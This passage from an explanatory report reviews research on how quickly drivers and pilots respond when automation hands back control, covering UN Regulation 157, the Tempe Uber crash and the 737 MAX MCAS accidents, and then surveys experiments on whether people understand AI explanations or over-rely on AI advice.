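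Liang and colleagues argue that takeover performance improves as drivers get more time, peaks, and then gradually declines. If a request comes long before any visible problem, the driver may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Too much time could also make drivers complacent. The right amount depends on speed. One study found 7 seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

There is much less evidence that long budgets cause harm than that short ones do. Liang and colleagues offer their curve as a proposal for future experiments to test. The measure of success also combines safety with comfort and efficiency, so a budget can be "too long" because it annoys people, even if it causes no more crashes. In one study, older participants preferred 45 seconds to 15.

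Zhang and colleagues prefer a time budget that adapts to the driver. A car could use a camera to detect that the driver is looking at a phone, predict a slow take-over and issue the request earlier. To do this at 120 km/h, the car must detect the obstacle 33 metres further away for each extra second of warning. They therefore recommend work on longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles, rather than on new kinds of alarm.

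### The ten-second rule

UN Regulation 157 turns some of these ideas into law. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes as performing the driving task instead of the driver on motorway-type roads. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a take-over request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally means stopping. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, unless the system or the car has a severe failure.

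The rule requires the car to keep driving safely while it waits for the driver to take over, but it does not guarantee the driver ten seconds before a crash. According to the text from UNECE, the UN commission behind the regulation, an active system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. If the car in front brakes hard, the system has to brake too, whether or not the driver has looked up.

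Ten seconds would be enough for nearly all the average take-over times in the meta-analysis. Most people could also work out roughly where the other cars are in that time, but they would judge the cars' speeds less well than if they had longer. The slowest driver in the Southampton study would still have been 15 seconds late. Under Regulation 157 the car would have started to stop by then, so safety doesn't depend on that driver. Bainbridge wanted something similar in 1983, an automatic response when a person can't be relied on to act in time.

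Stopping on a motorway is itself risky, particularly at high speed. The first version of the regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. A later version allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 the car must be able to change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs another 160 metres to stop at a moderate 4 m/s². It therefore has to request a takeover more than half a kilometre before a foreseeable limit, such as the end of a permitted stretch of road.

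The regulation's original text, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, also requires the car's own screens to stop showing films and other unrelated material as soon as the car demands that the driver take over. The car has no such control over a handheld phone, and holding a device is one of the things that delay drivers most in taking over.

Regulation 157 came into force on 22 January 2021. The United Nations lists 57 parties to it, and amendments continued into 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records that in May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed replacing the word "override" with "deactivate" in the regulation's introduction and requiring manufacturers to report critical incidents.

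In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The depositary received one of them, draft Regulation 185, on 28 July, according to a United Nations notice (2026). The regulation counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of the notice, so it was still a draft in early December.

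### Tempe: an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact

A take-over request can help only if the car detects the problem. The experiments were mostly designed on the assumption that it does, and only 34 of the 520 conditions in the meta-analysis had no request. In those 34, the average take-over time was 2.40 seconds, but drivers usually had a conspicuous cue to act.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds:

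| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The car's radar detected Herzberg |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path |
| 1.2 s | The software recognised an emergency but held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid needless emergency stops |
| About 1 s | The operator, who had been looking down at a phone, looked up |
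| 0.2 s | An alarm sounded |
| 0.02 s | The operator took the steering wheel |

Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving, and relied on the operator to step in. The car did not alert her to take over while she could still have prevented the collision.

The operator's take-over time was 0.18 seconds when measured from the alarm, as in most driving experiments, which is far shorter than any average in the meta-analysis. This figure is misleading because the first sign of the error came before the alarm, when Herzberg was in the road ahead and the car wasn't slowing down.

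The car was travelling at about 70 km/h. With hard braking of 7 m/s², it had to start slowing about 1.4 seconds before reaching her to stop in time. If a driver could have seen her as soon as the radar detected her, the driver would have had about 4.2 seconds to start braking. In the dark, the time may have been shorter. The Safety Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

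The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had assigned one operator to monitor a car that usually drove itself correctly, and had not provided a warning for when it failed to.

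## The 737 MAX accidents and the testing of assumed pilot response times, 2018 to 2025

Uber relied on its operator to catch the car's mistakes in time. Aircraft manufacturers rely on pilots similarly when they ask the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify a new design. FAA guidance includes an estimate, in seconds, of how long a pilot takes to notice a fault.

### Response times from 1968

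Sherry and Bashatah collected these figures. For faults in an autopilot, manufacturers assume that pilots take this long to recognise that something is wrong:

| Phase of flight | Assumed recognition time |
|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 3 s |
| Manoeuvring and approach | 1 s |
| Final part of landing, for example below 80 ft | None |

Under the FAA's flight test guide, test pilots wait before responding to a malfunction, allowing 1 second to detect it and 3 seconds to react. Sherry and Bashatah traced the 3-second figure to autopilot guidance dated 8 July 1968.

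A flight test of this kind shows whether a pilot can still recover the aircraft after a four-second delay, but not whether airline pilots would respond within four seconds. The test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, whereas a pilot on a routine flight expects no fault. Sherry and Bashatah add that crews watched their autopilots constantly when the three-second figure was new, and may watch today's more reliable ones less closely. Manufacturers must formally justify an assumed recognition time only if it is shorter than one second.

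### How Boeing assessed MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, and they tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing on the tail. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted, and a high reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor could activate it.

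Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. To stop MCAS for good, pilots had to follow the "runaway stabilizer" procedure, which includes setting two cutout switches and trimming the aircraft by hand.

After two MAX aircraft crashed, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had judged the danger of MCAS acting when it shouldn't. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing made, in line with FAA guidance:

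- Pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, for example by re-trimming.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

On this basis Boeing rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determines how reliable the system has to be. According to the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the current guidance on safety assessments, a major failure need only be remote, while a catastrophic one must be extremely improbable and must not result from any single failure. A catastrophic rating would have been hard to reconcile with software that one faulty sensor could trigger.

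Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would have, and pilots responded to the turning trim wheel, the heavier control column and the falling nose. After Boeing decided in 2016 to change how MCAS behaved at low speed, it had pilots repeat the evaluation, and the rating stayed the same.

Because the engineers moved the stabilizer directly, the test left out all the other effects of a faulty sensor. In a real failure, the control column shakes to warn of a stall, and messages appear because the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The Daily Herald quotes Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, as saying that this scenario "never got evaluated in the simulator".

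### What three crews did

MCAS acted on false readings on three flights that the NTSB compared:

| Flight | Error in the left sensor | Crew's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Countered several movements, then used the cutout switches | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements, the last few only partly | 189 people died |
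| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Countered two movements, then used the cutout switches | 157 people died |

The error is the difference between the left and right sensors. On all three flights, the control column began shaking at or just after take-off, before MCAS activated, so the crews were already dealing with a stall warning and unreliable instruments when the nose started to drop.

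Lion Air 610 shows why researchers have to define an override carefully. Its pilots repeatedly countered MCAS with the trim switches for six minutes, but MCAS could act again five seconds after each correction. They needed to use the cutout switches to stop it. In a test that counted every correction as a timely override, this crew would have scored very well until shortly before it lost control.

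Boeing had concluded that pilots would identify a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer, but on the accident flights the first movements lasted nine or ten seconds and then stopped. This may have made the fault harder to identify. The crew that landed safely noticed the pattern only after several movements. Its captain set the switches to cutout, returned them to normal, saw the problem come back and cut the power again.

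On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS first moved the stabilizer for nine seconds. The captain first used the trim switches about 3 seconds after that movement ended, or roughly 12 seconds after it began. He would already have been pulling on the column to keep the aircraft climbing, but Boeing had assumed that pilots would also re-trim immediately. MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds after he stopped trimming, and the crew used the cutout switches only after that, more than 17 seconds after MCAS first acted.

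By then, stopping MCAS was not enough. The switches prevented further movement but left the stabilizer nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling back on the control column. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had issued instructions to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight, but pilots following them still had to reverse any stabilizer movement MCAS had already caused.

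The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It cited research showing that competing alerts can narrow attention and delay responses, and it compared the accidents with Air France flight 447 in 2009, whose crew received a series of failure messages that didn't help them diagnose blocked airspeed sensors. Competing alerts are a reasonable explanation for how the 737 MAX crews responded, but the three 737 MAX flights don't isolate the alerts' effect. Measuring it would require giving pilots the same stabilizer fault with and without the other warnings. The evidence against Boeing's assessment is stronger, because none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

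### The same emergency with and without warning

Surprise may also have slowed the crews. Steve Casner, a NASA research psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams had tested its effect in a study published in 2013. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) explains that, after several fatal crashes in which crews hadn't applied what they had learned, they wanted to know whether emergency training prepares pilots for real events.

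Casner and colleagues tested 18 pilots on a stall, wind shear close to the ground and an engine failure on take-off, both when the pilots expected the event and when they didn't. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* reports that the pilots responded more slowly to unexpected events and carried out the procedures less correctly. The study took no physiological measurements, so the cause could have been surprise at an event that didn't fit the pilots' expectations, or startle, the body's reflex to something sudden.

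The pilots did better when they expected the emergencies, so they knew how to handle them. A certification test with forewarned pilots is likely to miss this effect of surprise. A sample of eighteen is enough to detect a large effect, but it is too small to estimate well how long the slowest 1% of pilots take to respond, which may determine whether a design is safe.

### The probability of acting too late

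Sherry and Bashatah would apply their 0.1% limit on late interventions by replacing the single assumed time with two distributions. For each hazard, manufacturers would establish the shortest, most likely and longest time available before harm occurs, and measure how long operators take to complete the procedure across a range of scenarios.

Suppose that pilots' response times to a fault follow a log-normal distribution, the right-skewed curve used earlier for drivers. The median is 4 seconds, and the natural logarithms of the times have a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean is then about 4.5 seconds. If *m* is the median, *σ* the log standard deviation and *w* the time window, the probability of acting too late is:

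P(too late) = 1 − Φ(ln(*w*/*m*) / *σ*)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a window of 8 seconds, ln(8/4)/0.5 is 1.39, and 8.3% of the curve lies above that. Other windows give these results:

| Time window | Responses that come too late |
|---|---|
| 4.5 s | 40% |
| 8 s | 8.3% |
| 12 s | 1.4% |
| 18.8 s | 0.1% |

If a design allowed pilots twice the median response time, one pilot in twelve would still respond too late. To meet the 0.1% standard, the window has to be more than four times the average response time.

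The result also depends on whether the pilots tested knew the fault was coming. Suppose they did, and that surprise raises the median response time to 6 seconds and the log standard deviation to 0.7. About 5% of surprised pilots would then miss the 18.8-second window, fifty times the permitted share.

More responses come too late when the time available varies. If every window is exactly 12 seconds, 1.4% of the original group's responses are late. This rises to about 3.0% if the windows vary independently of the pilot's response time, with a median of 12 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.3. A crew at low altitude has less time than one at cruising height, so using a single typical window can miss the most dangerous cases.

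Sherry and Bashatah also suggest estimating response times by computer before anyone has built a simulator. An analyst breaks the procedure into steps and rates the cue for each one. A clearly labelled light in front of the pilot should prompt a faster response than a step the pilot has to remember, and a rarely used step should take longer than a familiar one. The computer draws a time for each step, adds them up and repeats the process many times. When Sherry and Bashatah tried using the AI model Claude to turn a manual into such steps, they found the text often lacked the most important part, the cue for the operator to take over. A simulation could compare two versions of a procedure with little effort, but its absolute figures would be only as accurate as the times the analyst assigned to each step.

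### Crashes that no driver could have prevented

Sherry and Bashatah judged seven of ten rear-end collisions impossible to prevent, however quickly the driver responded. The driver would have had to brake at more than 0.7 *g*, about 6.9 m/s². In the other three, the driver responded but needed to brake harder.

At 100 km/h, a car braking at 0.7 *g* needs about 56 metres to stop. If a bend hides a stationary car until it is 50 metres away, a driver who brakes instantly will still hit it. Certification tests of the driver's response would be pointless in that case.

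The figure of seven in ten may be too high, because the criterion covers only braking. For one crash, Sherry and Bashatah list changing lanes as another possible response. The only automation active in that crash was a forward-collision warning, so it provides little evidence about people supervising a car that drives itself. Ten collisions are also too few to estimate how common unpreventable crashes are.

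### Three thousand trials without a failure

Even where pilots do have time, 0.1% is a difficult standard to verify. If the true probability of acting too late is *p*, the chance of seeing no late responses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.1%, a manufacturer needs enough trials to make a perfect result unlikely at that rate:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 2,995

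One late response would raise the required number of trials to about 4,740. Even a design with a true late-response rate of 0.05%, half the permitted maximum, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a late response. Each trial also requires a different pilot, as in any first-failure test.

Fitting a curve to a smaller sample gives an unreliable estimate. Suppose the log-normal distribution above came from 18 pilots. Even if the median of 4 seconds were exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the log standard deviation would run from about 0.37 to 0.75, so the window needed for a 0.1% failure rate could be anywhere from about 13 to 41 seconds. The calculation also assumes that the slowest pilots follow the same curve as everyone else, which would be wrong if a few misdiagnosed the fault and never carried out the right procedure.

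A small test can still expose a bad assumption about how quickly pilots respond. If one pilot in five would respond too late, a test of 18 pilots who don't expect the failure has a 98% chance of including at least one who does. Boeing could have run such a test of MCAS with a false sensor reading and all the resulting alerts. A late response would have given Boeing reason to reconsider the "major" rating, although the test would not have proved that the design met the 0.1% standard even if every pilot had responded in time.

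### What regulators changed

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a fault, and the FAA to develop validated methods for checking assumptions about pilots. It also called for cockpit systems that show crews which action comes first. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

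Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020, adding requirements for safety assessments and human-factors evaluations. Research on response times started more slowly. The FAA (2021) reported that it was starting a review of research on how quickly pilots respond to alerts. In an October 2024 report to the FAA (2024), an advisory committee still described an "urgent need" for experiments on how alerts should direct pilots' attention, and asked for the work to begin as soon as possible.

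A working group of the manufacturers' association GAMA included pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots among twelve topics arising from the accidents (GAMA, 2023). The group followed with GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), which it submitted to regulators in the United States, Europe, Canada and Brazil, and *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation*, which covers how many pilots should take part in certification tests and what training they should have.

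In August 2024, the FAA standardised its rules for assessing aircraft systems in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The accompanying guidance sets higher expectations for manufacturers that rely on pilots to deal with a fault. They should verify that crews will recognise the warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time, consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and not use pilots as a substitute for sound design.

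But the same guidance says that calculating the probability of crew errors is "not currently considered feasible". Manufacturers may still assume in the analysis that the crew succeeds if the warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive. The FAA requires them to examine this assumption more carefully but sets no limit on the share of crews who may respond too late.

Its caution about numbers is understandable, because a precise estimate would require testing many pilots, but assuming that crews will respond in time amounts to setting their probability of failure at zero. Suppose a fault destroys the aircraft whenever the crew responds too late, and the aim is no more than one such loss in a billion flight hours, the FAA's figure for "extremely improbable". The fault can then occur once in a million hours if 0.1% of crews respond too late, but only once in 83 million hours if 8.3%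 do. Even a rough estimate of the crew's failure rate would change how reliable the equipment has to be. Nuclear analysts already make such estimates for operator actions during a fire.

The FAA also aimed to revise its guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025, according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*.

The aircraft have changed more. Boeing redesigned the MCAS software after the Lion Air crash to add layers of protection. When the FAA (2026) certified the smaller MAX 7 in August, it said it had carried out or directly reviewed significant work on human factors and crew alerts. CAPA's *Boeing receives FAA certification for 737 MAX 7* (2026) reports that the FAA required updates to the flight control software and the alerting system.

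In October 2026 the FAA certified the MAX 10, the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 act. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports that it has an improved angle-of-attack system. By October 2029, existing MAX aircraft must have a system that deals with false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings. On the Lion Air flight that landed safely, the stall warning had shaken the control column from take-off to landing.

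These changes make the aircraft less likely to act on false data from a faulty sensor and give the crew less to deal with if it does. The FAA still relies on pilots when it judges other faults. Two weeks before the FAA certified the MAX 10, *FAA Finds No Risk with 737 MAX Software* (Brooks, 2026) reported the agency's decision that a navigation software fault posed no risk, partly because pilots "retain full control of the aircraft".

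## Experiments on whether people take in AI explanations, 2018 to 2026

Pilots with full control of an aircraft can still lose minutes working out what its software is doing, as the crew near Cali did. Computer scientists hoped to spare users of machine-learning systems this problem by adding explanations of the systems' output. Many judged an explanation by whether it looked sensible to them. From about 2018, several groups tested whether explanations helped other people understand a system, and whether people who understood it caught more of its mistakes.

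### What an explanation can look like

Suppose an aid recommends refusing a loan. Its explanation could take several forms:

| Form | What the loan officer might see |
|---|---|
| Highlighted features | Marks on the two facts that counted most, a low income and a missed payment |
| Examples | Four earlier applicants whom the aid treats as similar |
| Counterfactual | A note that the aid would have recommended approval if the income had been £4,000 higher |
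| Rules | "Refuse if the applicant has missed a payment and earns less than £20,000" |
| Written reasons | A paragraph arguing that the applicant will probably default |

Some models, such as a short list of rules, serve as their own explanation. For more complicated models, a separate program, commonly LIME or SHAP, estimates how much each feature contributed in a particular case. These estimates can be wrong. Computer scientists call an explanation "faithful" if it accurately describes how the model reached its output, but faithfulness does not measure whether a reader understood the explanation.

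### How researchers test understanding

| Test | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output | The person can work out what the model will do | Whether the person would notice that the output is wrong |
| Answering questions about the explanation | The person can find and use the information | Whether the person would look for it unprompted |
| Spotting the model's errors | The person rejects wrong advice | Whether the explanation helped, since the person may have known the answer |
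| Rating one's own understanding | The person feels well informed | Whether the feeling is justified |
| Reading time | How long the person spent | What the person was doing in that time |
| Eye tracking | Where the person looked | Whether the person took it in |

As in the driving experiments, eye movements give only an upper limit on understanding. People may look at something for a long time because they are studying it or because it confuses them, and a short look may come from an expert or from someone who has given up. To tell these cases apart, researchers can ask straight afterwards a question that only the explanation answers.

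Reading time is also ambiguous. *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (2023) used response times to compare explanations of models that classify text. In two of three experiments, people responded faster on average with explanations drawn from the model's internal weights than with random ones. But they also took longer over longer texts, and tended to respond faster when the model's confidence in the category was higher. A researcher who ignored text length and case difficulty could mistake their effects for differences in the quality of the explanations.

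### Length and unfamiliar ideas

People bring their own knowledge to most tasks, which makes it hard to tell what they learned from an explanation. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, avoided this by asking people to recommend meals or medicines for imaginary aliens. Participants saw a few facts about an alien and a set of rules that supposedly explained a machine-learning system's recommendations. Depending on the question, they predicted the recommendation, judged whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

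Each of the six experiments had 150 recruits. Each extra line of rules added about 1 second to the response time, so ten lines took 8 or 9 seconds longer than two. Each new concept, meaning a combination of facts that recurred in the rules, added about 6 seconds, so five concepts took 24 seconds longer than one. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules named each combination and defined it once than when the rules spelled it out every time, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. An earlier paper, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), reported the same unexpected result.

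None of these changes clearly affected accuracy. But Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people could deal with a harder explanation by taking longer, which an operator with a deadline can't do. In the vehicle task, which had a 25-second limit, four additional concepts would have used up nearly all the time.

Results also depended on the kind of question. In the two experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer what-if questions than prediction questions, and their odds of answering correctly were only about a fifth to a quarter as high. Checking a recommendation, which is closest to an operator's job, also generally took longer than predicting one. A good score on prediction questions is therefore weak evidence of how well people would do on the other kinds.

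These results come from fairly capable participants. Only 367 of the 900 recruits remained in the analysis, mainly because many failed the practice questions. Some of those who failed were probably rushing to collect their fee, but others may have been unable to use the rules at all.

### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

Someone who can predict a model's output should be well placed to notice its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 people who estimated apartment prices on Manhattan's Upper West Side with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, but only some also saw the model's formula. The simpler version of the formula used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area.

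In the first experiment, people who saw the simple formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. Everyone then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two extra ones raised its predicted price by $700,000. Although the formula showed the cause of the error, people who could see it stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

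In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned that they would have a model. The researchers could then calculate how far its prediction moved them:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.3 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.75. This measures how much the advice influenced the person, whether or not the advice was good. The simple visible formula had no more influence than a hidden formula with eight features. This time, people who saw a formula did no worse on the unusual apartments.

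Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had overloaded people, making them overlook the odd layout unless they had already thought about the apartment themselves. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who did not see the message, participants shown the formula were again worse at correcting the price, but this difference essentially disappeared among those who did. This result fits the overload explanation, though the message might also have helped people who had noticed the layout but found the formula convincing.

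### Why ratings and proxy tasks mislead

Predicting a model's output is a proxy task: it stands in for the decision people will have to make in practice. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, used the same material to test both the proxy task and the decision itself. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained each judgement either with four photographs of meals it treated as similar or with a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

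In the proxy task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, another 102 judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with the AI's advice and both kinds of explanation.

| | Example photographs | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
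| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

Because the question had only two answers, anyone who was correct when the AI was wrong must have rejected its advice. People overrode 63% of the wrong advice when shown photographs and 48% when shown ingredient lists, and they rejected only slightly more good advice with photographs. The approximate *d′* was 1.1 with photographs and 0.8 with lists. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the photographs of fries made the mistake easy to see.

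The proxy task did not show this advantage, since people predicted the AI equally well with either explanation. In the real task, most people trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, so a designer relying on their ratings would have chosen the worse explanation. People also rated their understanding of the AI about equally with both.

Buçinca and colleagues think proxy tasks mislead because they force people to study the explanation, which someone making a real decision can ignore. Asking people to think aloud may have a similar effect. When 11 people did the real task while talking through their reasoning, 8 preferred the photographs, as most people in the proxy task had. The explanation is tentative because this group was small and mostly graduate students. The main results are firmer because the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same pattern.

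### Explanations that persuade

An explanation is also an argument for the advice, so it may convince people even when the advice is wrong. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), using an AI about as accurate as its users so that deferring to it would bring little benefit. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each condition. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the review or a short written argument for an answer to the logic question.

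On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted text supporting its answer. Adding explanations to confidence scores did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

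People's overall accuracy can stay the same even when an explanation makes them much worse at catching the AI's errors. If an AI is right 84% of the time, its right answers outnumber its errors by about five to one. An explanation could therefore lead people to accept 2 percentage points more of the right answers and miss 10 percentage points more of the errors without lowering overall accuracy.

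Book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could have judged those reviews correctly by themselves, so they may have recognised the errors and learned to rely on the AI less. Participants found out after every answer whether they were right, but operators in real jobs often don't.

The researchers also tried an explanation that highlighted evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was below its median. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews in each set, so doubting it more often helped only if people doubted it on the other 7.

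Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. In the comments that Bansal and colleagues analysed, 138 participants mentioned using explanations, but only 17 said they had used them for this purpose, while 29 said they had used the highlights to read faster.

### Making people think first

If people accept advice because it comes with a ready-made argument, a designer can delay the advice until they have thought about the problem. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues compared three ways of doing this, which they call "cognitive forcing functions". Participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

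The 199 people in the analysis looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. The AI was wrong about the ingredient on a quarter of the meals. The table covers only the choice of ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
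| Followed the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance on the AI, but they still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. It also didn't improve overall accuracy, because people caught more of the AI's errors but made less use of its good advice. The averages imply that people who saw the advice at once were right on about 72% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 67% for those who had to think first.

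When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least, so such designs may be hard to sell. Time is another obstacle, because a 30-second wait would be longer than the entire time limit in the vehicle task.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Accepting advice without reading the explanation can be a sensible choice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that checking an explanation in earlier experiments often took about as much effort as doing the task. Someone who has to read a long argument about a passage might as well read the passage. On this view, people check when the effort is worth it, which can be written roughly as:

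effort of checking < chance that the advice is wrong × loss from accepting wrong advice

The researchers tested this idea on 731 people in five studies. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's suggested route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, that route went through a wall.

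Highlighting reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference on small and medium ones, which people could solve fairly easily. Written directions ("left, left, up, right") contained the same information as the highlighting but were no better than no explanation, because people had to trace them through the maze step by step.

An even clearer display turned the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of its 15 users followed wrong advice, but with so few participants the true rate could be as high as 18%.

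Higher rewards also reduced reliance on wrong suggestions in a study of 114 people, which compared paying 50 cents and 1 cent for a correct answer. With an AI that is wrong a fifth of the time, a check that always finds the right exit is worth 10 cents on average at the higher reward and 0.2 cents at the lower. If the AI were wrong once in a hundred mazes, the same check would be worth half a cent even at the higher reward. Like the model of how often operators should look at a gauge, the framework therefore predicts that people will check a more accurate aid less.

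These experiments show that over-reliance isn't inevitable, but mazes are unusually well suited to explanations because every wrong answer came with visible proof of the error. A loan recommendation, by contrast, can be based on a true and relevant fact, such as a missed payment, and still be wrong.

Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) generalize from this difference to argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Finding a route through a large maze takes a long search, but checking a proposed route only requires following it. Similarly, a quotation from a trusted source can confirm the answer to a factual question. Highlighting the words that led a program to call a review positive shows how it reached its answer, but readers still have to judge whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld consider it largely irrelevant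 for verification whether an explanation is faithful.

They support the argument with 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21, the explanation didn't allow verification, and together they did no better than the better of the two alone. In the remaining three, they did better together than either alone, with or without explanations.

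The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the studies' results were available. A stronger test would have other people classify the explanations without knowing the results. Their standard is also demanding. The meal photographs didn't prove the right answer, but they still helped people reject wrong advice.

The vehicle task is harder to explain with this argument. Participants could check the Recommender's graphs against the map, but seeing the graphs barely raised their overrides of wrong advice. Perhaps comparing every symbol saved them little work, since they could usually choose the right vehicle without any aid. Fok and Weld's account allows for this because they describe verification as a matter of degree. Some errors also cannot be checked by the time a decision is due. When deciding whether to release a prisoner, for example,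 nobody can verify a prediction that the prisoner will reoffend.

### Advice under time pressure

Being able to check an explanation helps little if someone runs out of time. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) adapted the alien task to study this problem. Participants worked through rules to prescribe medicines, and the AI explained its recommendation by giving an intermediate step that led to it. One group saw the recommendation and explanation before answering, and a second saw them only after giving a first answer. A third group got a random mixture of these two formats and puzzles without any help, and a fourth had no AI.

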